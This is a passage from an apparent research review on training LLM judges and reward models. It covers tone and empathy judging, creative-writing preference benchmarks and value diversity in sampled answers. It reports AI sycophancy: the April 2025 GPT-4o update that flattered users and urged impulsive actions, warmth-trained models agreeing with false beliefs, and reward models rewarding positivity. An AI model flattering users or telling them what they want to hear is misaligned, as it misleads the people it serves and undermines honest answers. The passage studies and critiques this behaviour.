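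Pairs for the second kind of judge can therefore be constructed if a person or model sorts the requests by the tone they call for. RLCD doesn't do this, since it draws its descriptions at random. Mu and colleagues did it for refusals, using a written policy to determine which requests deserved a sympathetic one. The match feature also has to come from the seed model, because the judge must recognize what tone a request calls for before the pairs can teach it to prefer that tone.

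Sorting fails when the request doesn't give enough information, as with the lock request that could come from a tenant or a burglar. A third user writes, "My father died on Tuesday. What does the bank need to close his account?" Some people would want a sentence of condolence before the list of documents, while others have already heard many condolences and would want only the list.

### What human labels do about positive wording

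When people choose the better answer, no one has to write a rule about tone, but their choices can still amount to one. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on 160,800 pairs compared by people, taken from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their baseline was an earlier version of the model that had not been trained on these pairs.

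The team had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer for 19 features, including harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment, and then estimated how many points of reward were associated with each feature. Before training on the human comparisons, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text, all else being equal. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher. The training also strengthened the reward for positive sentiment, though nobody had set that as a goal.

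Revel and colleagues then took a random 1 per cent of the pairs, about 1,600, and had another model rewrite the answers in a different tone while keeping their meaning. They used a text-similarity model to control for changes in meaning. The reward model's agreement with the original human choices fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same, sentiment was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.13. The odds also rose by a significant factor of 1.12 when, according to the paper's notation, the rejected answer became more positive, although the accompanying sentence refers to the chosen answer.

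These effects are small. If 10 per cent of pairs would have switched anyway, multiplying the odds by 1.13 raises that to about 11 per cent. People also didn't compare the rewritten answers, so their preferences might have switched in some pairs too. But the direction matches the toy judge's. People chose the more positive answer often enough that the reward model learned to reward positivity itself, even in rewrites that said the same thing more cheerfully. Human labels can vary with each request, which a fixed construction rule can't, but a reward model may still learn the average preference.

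### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger failure of this kind reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it aimed to please the user. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

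The reward signals in this update were not constructed pairs. OpenAI trains such updates on a weighted mix of signals that reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written principles for model behaviour, and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

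Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests. It gave the model to a small number of users for comparison with the existing one, and its own experts talked to it. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style. But nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

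The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

The GPT‑4o incident is only indirect evidence about judges, but it shows how hard tone is to label by any method. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer at that moment, and someone whose impulsive plan has just been praised may well give one. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the rollback, OpenAI also noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". That applies equally to a judge with one fixed idea of good tone.

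### Models as judges of empathy

There is good evidence that language models can already recognize tone quite well. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. They rated the conversations using four published or newly designed sets of questions. The 21 questions included whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions and whether they encouraged the person to say more.

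Three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers, and three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered the questions. The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Median agreement was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating. This puts Gemini at about the experts' level, but it doesn't show that Gemini rates better than an expert, because the median of three ratings is less noisy than any one of them. Median agreement between crowdworkers and experts was 0.33 according to the results section and the 21 published values, although the discussion section reports 0.20.

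The models did best where the text contains plain signs of a quality. Agreement between Gemini and the experts was 0.86 on encouraging the other person to elaborate, which mostly means asking questions. On dismissing someone's emotions it was only 0.17, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. This weakness matters for a judge of tone because a dismissive reply can look supportive. In one conversation, the experts found a reply that began "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has, but one crowdworker found it validating.

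This study counts against any claim that judges cannot detect tone. However, the models were not trained on contrast pairs for the task, so the study shows what a seed model can do without them, not what pairs would add. The questions also measure how much of a quality a reply contains, whereas a judge has to decide how much it should contain. The question sets differ on this, since one counts practical advice as support and another lists unsolicited advice alongside dismissing emotions.

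People who received the support also judged it differently from the experts. They rated the replies on six qualities, and the median agreement with their ratings was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the support-seekers and crowdworkers may look alike simply because both rated generously. Even so, a builder who wants to label the more empathic of two replies has to choose between the trained experts' standard and the recipient's feelings, which can favor different replies.

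### What warmth can cost

Rewriting an answer to be warmer while keeping its content seems like a clean way to isolate tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, did this with 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewriting every model reply in a warmer style and training five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites. If only the style had changed, the models should have become warmer without becoming less accurate.

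Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.43 percentage points in tests on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and requests involving conspiracy theories. The largest rise, 8.6 points, was on medical questions. The average is smaller than the increases of 10 to 30 points mentioned in the abstract. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without any personal context. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

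Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the loss of accuracy. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Simply instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. Something about warmth itself therefore seems responsible. One plausible reason is that people soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to do this when it is being warm.

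The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the later published version, uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example of the problem. Most models label it a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". The newer title also makes the more careful claim that training for warmth *can* reduce accuracy.

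These experiments trained answering models by imitation, so they don't show that a judge trained on warm and cold pairs would make the same mistake. They do suggest how spillover could cause it. If kind words and agreement raise the same feature, pairs that reward kind words will also raise the score of an answer that agrees with a false belief. An answering model trained on those scores would then be most likely to make this mistake with someone like the grieving user, for whom the warm answer is better.

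A builder can make pairs to counter this. For a user whose father died of a heart attack and who believes coughing would have saved him, the builder could write a warm and accurate answer, a plain and accurate one, and a warm one that agrees with the false belief. Ranking them in that order teaches the judge to value warmth, but less than accuracy. Whether the judge would still do so in conversations unlike the training pairs is untested. The test would have to include sad users with false beliefs, because plain factual questions show only part of the loss of accuracy.

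## Creative writing: choosing between two competent texts

Someone building contrast pairs can simply ask a model for a warmer answer, but it is much harder to describe what separates a memorable short story from a competent one. Both stories may be grammatical, on topic and free of errors, so the usual ways of making an answer worse do not produce such a pair. General-purpose judges do little better than chance on these pairs. The most promising remedy so far is to have professional writers improve a model's drafts and train the judge on the improvements.

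### Building WritingPreferenceBench

The main test is WritingPreferenceBench, which ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, an open-source research community, released in October 2025. As Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Correctness*, the team wanted pairs in which neither text had an objective fault, so that the two would differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect.

Two creative-writing instructors drafted briefs for 51 kinds of writing, from eulogies and advertising copy to science fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the briefs into full requests. One request asks for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator that no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Twenty models answered each request five times, producing about 100 texts per request.

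An automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored texts from 0 to 3. A 3 is creative and good enough to publish, a 2 is competent but predictable, a 1 is formulaic, and a 0 is fundamentally flawed or off topic. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts were similar in length. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. These rules exclude pairs on which people split evenly.

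### Why corruption can't make these pairs

The ordinary answer to a creative request typically scores a 2, meaning it is complete, well organized and predictable. Corrupting that answer can produce pairs in which a 2 beats something worse, but never a pair in which a 3 beats a 2, so these pairs can't teach the judge to recognize writing better than the ordinary answer.

Models wrote every text in WritingPreferenceBench, including the 3s, so the ceiling doesn't come from what models can write. Ying and colleagues found the 3s by sampling about 100 texts per request and paying people to pick out the good ones. Without people, a builder could sample just as many texts but would need a judge to find the best, which is what the builder is trying to train. Weak-model sampling might come closer if the larger model writes more 3s, but the two models' habits of style would leave signs of how the pairs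 were constructed.

Not all the pairs are this close, however. Because the scores in a pair differ by at least one point, a rejected text can only have scored 0, 1 or 2. If every score is a whole number, the published averages and standard deviations determine how many texts got each score:

| Score of the rejected text | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (competent) | 64% | 22% |
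| 1 (formulaic) | 33% | 67% |
| 0 (fundamentally flawed) | 3% | 11% |

Under the annotators' guidelines, a text that scores 1 has "significant issues", such as a rigid template or the wrong language. Both texts are therefore competent in about two-thirds of the English pairs, but in fewer than a quarter of the Chinese pairs.

The pairs also aren't as closely matched in length as the paper claims. The chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, so a few very long chosen texts account for much of the gap. A baseline that always picks the longer text, like the one Frick and colleagues ran on PPE, would show how often length alone identifies the chosen text.

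### Scores near chance, with one exception

Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 general-purpose language models acting as judges. Four of the reward models output only a score, and the other three write out their reasoning first. The table shows all seven reward models and three of the general-purpose judges.

| Judge | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | score only | 46.8 | 53.5 |
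| RM-Mistral-7B | score only | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | score only | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | score only | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasoning | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | general-purpose | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general-purpose | 65.7 | 62.7 |
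| OpenAI o3 | general-purpose | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The score-only models average 52.7 per cent across both languages, and the general-purpose judges average 53.9 per cent. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

Some of these averages differ clearly from chance, although the paper calls them indistinguishable from it. The standard error on the 1,200 English pairs is about 1.4 points, so RM-Mistral's 62.6 is far above guessing. In Chinese, o3's 42.0 is about four standard errors below guessing. It must have been responding to a real difference between the texts, but it more often chose the one the annotators liked less.

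Scores also vary widely between genres. On English pairs, o3 scored 72.0 per cent on poetry and 21.7 on scripts, and AceMath scored only 18.2 on Chinese poetry. Ying and colleagues take these differences as a sign that models rely on brittle rules for each genre. Small samples probably explain much of the variation. Nearly all the published scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of 1/11, and those for English scripts are multiples of 1/23, which suggests that those genres have only 11 and 23 pairs. If so, AceMath got two of 11 pairs right. A judge guessing at random would do that badly about 3 per cent of the time, and the paper reports more than 300 genre scores, so some this low could occur by chance. The low scores on English scripts may not be only noise, since 13 of the 14 general-purpose judges scored below 50, although all were tested on the same few pairs.

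### Doubts about the 81.8

The evidence that reasoning helps comes mostly from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Another model of the same size in its family scored 56.8 in English, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 62.5, level with the score-only RM-Mistral. Among the general-purpose judges, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy.

The score itself is also doubtful. The paper's discussion section gives 62.5 per cent as the best reward model's score across both languages, but the results include higher scores of 81.8 and 73.3. The same model's score on English scripts is 85.9, which falls between the scores for 19 correct out of 23 (82.6) and 20 correct (87.0). An average over several runs could produce 85.9, but the paper doesn't mention one.

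In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 59.8 for the same model on the English pairs, 22 points below the original figure. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, they report 57.4, within a point of the original, so the two teams' methods can't differ much in general.

The order of the two texts could explain part of the gap. If the better text always came first and the model tended to pick the first, its score would be too high. Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order moved the accuracy of one judge, RRM-7B, from 29.6 to 75.8 on one instruction-following test. But it changed the accuracy of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B by an average of only 4.6 points across six tests, so order probably isn't the whole explanation.

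Another part of the same table likely contains a reporting error. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English scores in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two models of such different sizes, one of them built for mathematics, are unlikely to agree that closely. Removing both English rows raises the average for score-only models from 52.7 to 54.7, which doesn't change the overall result.

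Other research also gives little reason to think that writing judges fail for lack of reasoning. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models across diverse preferences, reports that a score-only Skywork model did slightly better on writing (67.7) than on reasoning tasks (65.9), while a judge that reasons in words did worse on writing (62.4) than on reasoning tasks (65.7). The paper suggests that long texts vary more in formatting and phrasing, which may distract judges that reason in words. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning can lower a judge's accuracy on creative writing.

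### Newer judges on the same pairs

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, which introduces the LongJudgeBench test set. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that picks a different text when the order is swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy on the remaining pairs can be calculated from the published figures. The last column shows this accuracy.

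| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where order changed the choice | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9 | 21.3% | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 61.6 | 16.0% | 63.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 17.9% | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8 | 43.0% | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 62.0% | 72.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 | 10.6% | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 46.0% | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 78.7% | 55.4 |

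The average is 57.7 per cent, a little above the 55.5 per cent that the 14 earlier judges averaged on English pairs. With only 263 pairs, each score has a sampling error of about three points, so most of the ranking is uncertain.

Two different faults produce these low scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choice depended on the order of the texts in 62 per cent of the pairs, but it agreed with the annotators on 72 of the 100 pairs where order made no difference. Its weakness is mostly inconsistency, which a builder can reduce by training on constructed pairs in both orders, as Whitehouse and colleagues did with J1. Kimi-K2.6 was far more consistent, but it agreed with the annotators on only 57 per cent of the pairs where its choice stayed the same in both orders. Training on both orders would do little for that judge, because its consistent preferences often differ from the annotators'.

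Giving the judges explicit criteria hardly helped either, raising their average only from 57.7 to 57.8. Xu and colleagues did somewhat better by training one model to write criteria for each request and another to apply them, rewarding both when the verdict matched the preferred answer. Their judge scored 63.2 on the English pairs, the best in their comparison. They trained it on general preference data and note that none of the judges they compared had trained on writing.

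### What this says about constructed pairs

None of these results tests a judge trained only on constructed pairs. Ying and colleagues don't describe how their seven reward models were trained, and the seven don't include Self-Taught Evaluator, EvalPlanner or J1. The closest evidence is still that Self-Taught Evaluator showed no reliable gain on the writing questions in MT-Bench.

A judge can learn much less from a seed model about creative writing than about tone. If general-purpose models agree with trained annotators on 50 to 65 per cent of these pairs, a judge built from one will probably stay in that range unless its training pairs include better-than-ordinary writing.

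Training on people's preferences between stories helps somewhat. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a reward model trained this way that outperformed the comparison models overall. But it lagged on pairs of machine-written stories, and the paper says that finding the best of several similar, high-quality ones "remains a challenge".

### Training on editors' revisions

An editor who improves a model's draft puts the ordinary answer on the rejected side, which is what it takes to get past the ceiling. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained judges on pairs of this kind in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*

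The LAMP dataset has 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by language models and then revised by trained writers, who made about eight edits to each. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after revision. In one example, a narrator waits in a car during a storm. Among other changes, the editor cut a clause about the rain drumming out a rhythm to match the narrator's heartbeat, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

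The team labels each revision as better than its draft by assumption. But a person had to write each revision, so these pairs take human work that corrupted ones don't. The team trained on only 1,000 of them, compared with 22,000 pairs for J1. Its best judge started from ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Each revision provided four training examples: the pair in both orders and the two scores.

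The team compared this judge with untrained models and with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on five sets of pairs. For two of the sets, the team assumed that the published author's text was better.

| Test set | What each pair compares | Judge trained on edits | Pangram | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | a published author and an AI imitation | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
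| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| LAMP test | versions of the same AI draft | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic | a published author and a student's imitation | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena | two AI texts, by public vote | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

The judge's ten-point lead depends heavily on Synthetic Mirror, where recognizing machine prose is enough to get every pair right. Without that set, the averages are 67.9 for the judge, 63.5 for o3 and 56.2 for Pangram. GPT-4o scored 7.5 on Synthetic Mirror because it nearly always preferred the imitation to the original. In one printed example, a language model prefers an AI version of a restaurant scene to the original by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

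The LAMP test is better evidence that the judge learned something about quality. Professional writers ranked several versions of the same draft, and two-thirds of the pairs compare two versions that no person edited. The judge matched the writers' ranking 72.6 per cent of the time, 16 points more than the detector, so it can't have relied only on signs of machine authorship. GPT-4o and o3 scored below 50 per cent, so they tended to prefer the version the writers liked less.

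The gain doesn't extend to every kind of preference. On public votes, the judge performed at chance, behind both general-purpose models. Votes are noisy, but o3's score of 59.6 shows that they are partly predictable. What editors fix may differ from what the public votes for, much as trained experts and the people receiving support disagreed about empathy. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, the judge did no better than o3.

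These comparisons don't show how much the edits improved a given seed model. The team also trained Llama 3.1 70B on the same data. Its best version averaged 70.2, but the paper gives no score for Llama without that training.

### A check with professional writers

In the most direct test, the judge chose among competent machine-written texts. The team took 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and had versions of those models trained on the LAMP edits revise each draft 20 times. After discarding revisions that the judge scored below the draft, they gave nine professional writers three texts to rank: the draft, a random revision, and the revision the judge scored highest.

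The judge's choice had the best average rank, 1.58, followed by the random revision at 2.09 and the draft at 2.26. The writers agreed with the judge's preferences 66 per cent of the time overall. Individual writers sided with the judge only 55 per cent of the time when its scores for the two texts were half a point or less apart, and 80 per cent of the time when they were more than three points apart.

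This is good evidence that pairs that contrast an ordinary answer with a better one can teach a judge to pick the better of two sound texts. But the test favoured the judge, because it had learned from the same edits as the revising models, so the revisions were likely to differ in the very ways it had learned to reward.

A builder could save money by having a model edit the drafts and labeling every revision as better, but those labels would often be wrong. A random revision ranked only slightly above the draft, even after the judge had removed the revisions it scored lowest. The builder would still need people, or a judge that people had already trained, to check the labels.

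### A higher ceiling

Training on edits exposes a judge to better writing, but the best text in any LAMP pair is still an edited machine paragraph. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a judge trained only on these pairs isn't fully able to reward better human writing. To address this, they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, with each paragraph assigned a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, with each assigned a score of 7.5.

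The retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. It gave the language models of early 2025 medians between 4.8 and 6.6 when they worked only from a short summary. Some of this gap comes from the assigned scores, because the five authors are also among those the judge scored. Still, the result shows that the judge can generalize from a few very good examples to other good writing.

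The judge also worked well on drafts whose quality fell between that of its training examples. It had trained only on drafts with none or all of an editor's changes, but when the team applied the changes one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 with each change. It's less clear whether the judge could recognize writing better than anything in its training data, and the decision to add the award-winning paragraphs suggests that the team didn't expect it to.

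## Values on which people differ: what sampled answers leave out

Trained writers agreed about stories often enough for their rankings to serve as labels. But when an answer touches on religion, family or authority, people may disagree because they want different things from it, and then no single ranking suits everyone. Contrast pairs can fail even before anyone labels them, because language models tend to give everyone answers with similar values. Two sampled answers often don't differ in values at all, so a judge can't learn anything about values from comparing them.

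*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper first posted in July 2025, compares what people want from chatbots with what 21 models give them. It gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply hopes that the user's faith will bring strength, and another says that healing takes time. A religious user may want the reply about faith, while someone else may find it intrusive. If the model never writes that reply, nobody can choose it, and a dataset of people's choices won't show who would have.

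### Sixty requests in five countries

The study uses two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values stress reason, individual choice and openness to social change.
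- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values stress economic and physical security, and tend to go with low trust and little tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values stress environmental protection, acceptance of foreigners and gay people, gender equality and a say in political decisions.

Zhang and colleagues chose 60 everyday requests, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom." For each request, they had Llama 3.3 70B write answers from different points of view. They picked three of these by hand, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced between them, and used Llama's default answer as the fourth. About 70 per cent of the requests used one of the two dimensions above, and the rest used gender roles or individualism.

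The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the requests and picked a favourite from the four answers to each. The team scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

In every country the scores peaked near "balanced", but many people leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations of values. The countries barely differed. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were everyday ones, whereas Inglehart and Welzel used questions about God, abortion and national pride.

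These averages leave out the times a person chose Llama's default answer, which happened in 61 per cent of choices in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India. Choosing at random would give 25 per cent. A model's usual answer therefore suits many people, but it serves others poorly. Llama's default answer mostly expressed secular-rational or self-expression values.

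### How alike the models' answers are

The team gave the same requests to 21 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and sampled 20 answers to each. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced answer that people had seen. In English, nearly every model's average fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models' scores matched those of only 41 per cent of people.

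To get the 41 per cent figure, the team took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at or above both. But people's scores rest on very little data. Each person saw about 14 requests on the two dimensions, or around seven on each if they were evenly split. Excluding the default choices leaves about three per dimension for a typical American and between four and five for a typical Indian. Someone who chose at random among the three hand-picked answers would score at least 0.5 on both dimensions a little under 40 per cent of the time. If the lowest model scores were near 0.5, random choices would have given nearly the same figure. The 41 per cent is weak evidence that people hold stable, differing values, though the data the team collected later provide better evidence.

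The evidence about the models is much firmer, because it doesn't depend on people's scores. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers in sets of four, the largest number that people usually compare when labelling. Averaged across the models, only 15 per cent of the sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30 per cent at least one survival answer. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, did not reliably make the values in its answers more varied.

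These percentages allow a rough estimate for contrast pairs, which have only two answers. If the chance of a traditional answer were the same for every request, finding at least one in 15 per cent of sets would mean that about 4 per cent of single answers were traditional. About 8 per cent of sampled pairs would then contain exactly one traditional answer. For survival values, the figure is about 16 per cent. A judge would learn nothing about these values from most pairs, however good the labels were.

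The models' answers also varied by language. In French, Italian and Portuguese they leaned the same way, though less strongly. In Hindi some of the models shifted towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

### Training on answers with the same values

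Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this lack of variety prevents a model from learning values. They took requests from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from many backgrounds talked with chatbots, often about contested topics. For each request they prepared three sets of candidate answers: four independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 older models, and four answers that Llama wrote together when asked to express diverse values.

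A GPT-4o judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed a particular value, such as traditionalism. The team trained Llama models on those choices, and the same judge then compared the trained models' answers with the original models'. Because the same judge did both, the labels were correct by the test's standard. If training failed, the problem was probably the candidate answers.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama after supervised training followed by direct preference optimization. A score of 50 means training made no difference.

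| Value to learn | Four samples, one model | Answers from 21 models | Four diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |

When the candidate answers were sampled independently, training on traditional values had almost no effect. Sampling from 21 models instead of one helped a little, but asking one model for diverse answers helped far more. The row for secular-rational values best shows the effect of having no variation among the candidates. The model already leaned towards these values, but it could learn to express them more strongly only when some of the candidates didn't lean that way.

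The small model did learn something about self-expression from independent samples, scoring 67.6. Diverse answers didn't help every method. When the team put ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt instead of training the model, the small model scored 42.8 on survival values with diverse answers and 49.4 with PRISM's original ones. But the three methods that changed the model's weights all did better with diverse answers, on every value and at both model sizes.

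These experiments trained answering models rather than judges, so like the experiment on section headings they are only indirect evidence about judges.

### What shared values mean for weak-model sampling

Anyone who builds a weak-model pair assumes that the stronger model is better and that the two models differ in the qualities the judge should learn. The survey's 21 models included open ones from about 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and nearly all of them leaned the same way in English. If large and small models share these defaults, a strong model's answer and a weak one's will often express the same values. The pair can then teach a judge about errors, missing detail and clumsy wording, but not about religious comfort or deference to authority.

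This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues didn't build strong–weak pairs or train a judge on them. PRISM's answers came from models of differing quality, and the small Llama learned slightly more about traditional and survival values from them than from samples from one model, so pairs from different models probably differ somewhat in values. The two models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* came from one family, so their answers might be even more alike.

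The labels could be harmful when the models' values differ. Suppose a small model gives traditional answers in Hindi more often than a large one does. A builder who always labels the large model's answer as better would teach the judge that traditional Hindi answers are worse, because the method treats every difference between the models as a difference in quality.

Papers also disagree about how similar models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed just two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models and found more than two clusters on all 12 topics it tried. It also objects to the original baseline, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts. Two answers about time will naturally be more alike than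 an answer about time and one about cooking. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.

The objection doesn't apply directly to the values survey, because Zhang and colleagues had a judge classify each answer's values instead of measuring its similarity to others. But models could differ more, or less, in their wording and metaphors than in their values, so a builder has to check the particular quality the judge should learn.

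### Asking for answers that differ

The third set of candidate answers in the experiment came from *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Ordinary sampling draws each answer independently. Zhang and colleagues instead used a single prompt asking one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", so that the model could make each answer different from the ones before it.

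They print GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four ordinary samples all begin with "Of course!" and nearly all ask what is on the user's mind. When asked for diverse replies, the model wrote one suggesting that the user may need human company, one offering to talk through the task, one proposing just five minutes of work, and one saying that life isn't all about productivity.

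With this prompt, which names neither value, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share containing a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Models can evidently write such answers, so the low shares in ordinary sampling reflect what they write by default.

A builder who wants pairs that differ in religious comfort can produce them easily, but still has to decide which answer to mark as chosen. Among grieving users who haven't mentioned religion, neither a reply about faith nor a reply about time is better for everyone.

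### Recognizing a value and knowing whom to favour

A judge can often identify which values an answer expresses. When Zhang and colleagues tested their GPT-4o judge on the survey's hand-picked answers, it identified the more secular-rational answer 80 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the language, and the more self-expressive one 88 to 91 per cent of the time. The judge had no training on contrast pairs. It used a prompt that defined each dimension and instructed it to choose the answer with more of one value.

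In the training experiments, too, the prompt told the judge which value to look for. An ordinary judge has to decide between the two replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" without that instruction. Suppose that 30 per cent of people prefer the reply about faith, and that a toy judge has a single feature, which is 1 for religious comfort and 0 otherwise. Training on many people's choices moves its weight *w* until the predicted win rate matches the observed one:

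sigmoid(w) = 0.3, so w = ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85

Trained on human labels, the judge now accurately predicts that the reply about faith wins 30 per cent of the time. But it always picks the other reply, which is the wrong choice for three people in ten. If a builder had instead constructed every pair with the reply about faith on the rejected side, the weight would have kept falling with each pair until the judge gave that reply almost no chance of winning.

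A judge could learn to favour the reply about faith if the message included more about the user, for example by beginning, "Our priest has been so kind, but I'm struggling with a loss". A builder can make pairs for such cases because the request then shows which answer is better, as it did for the user who wanted a blunt code review.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge by a particular person's preferences, reports that the best current models struggle significantly. Collecting more data from each person may not be enough to fix this. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict how individual annotators will label a text were more accurate for people with popular opinions, but that the number of training labels a person had supplied had no significant effect on accuracy. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests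 that even a judge designed to respect disagreement could serve people with unusual values worst.

### What the human comparisons add

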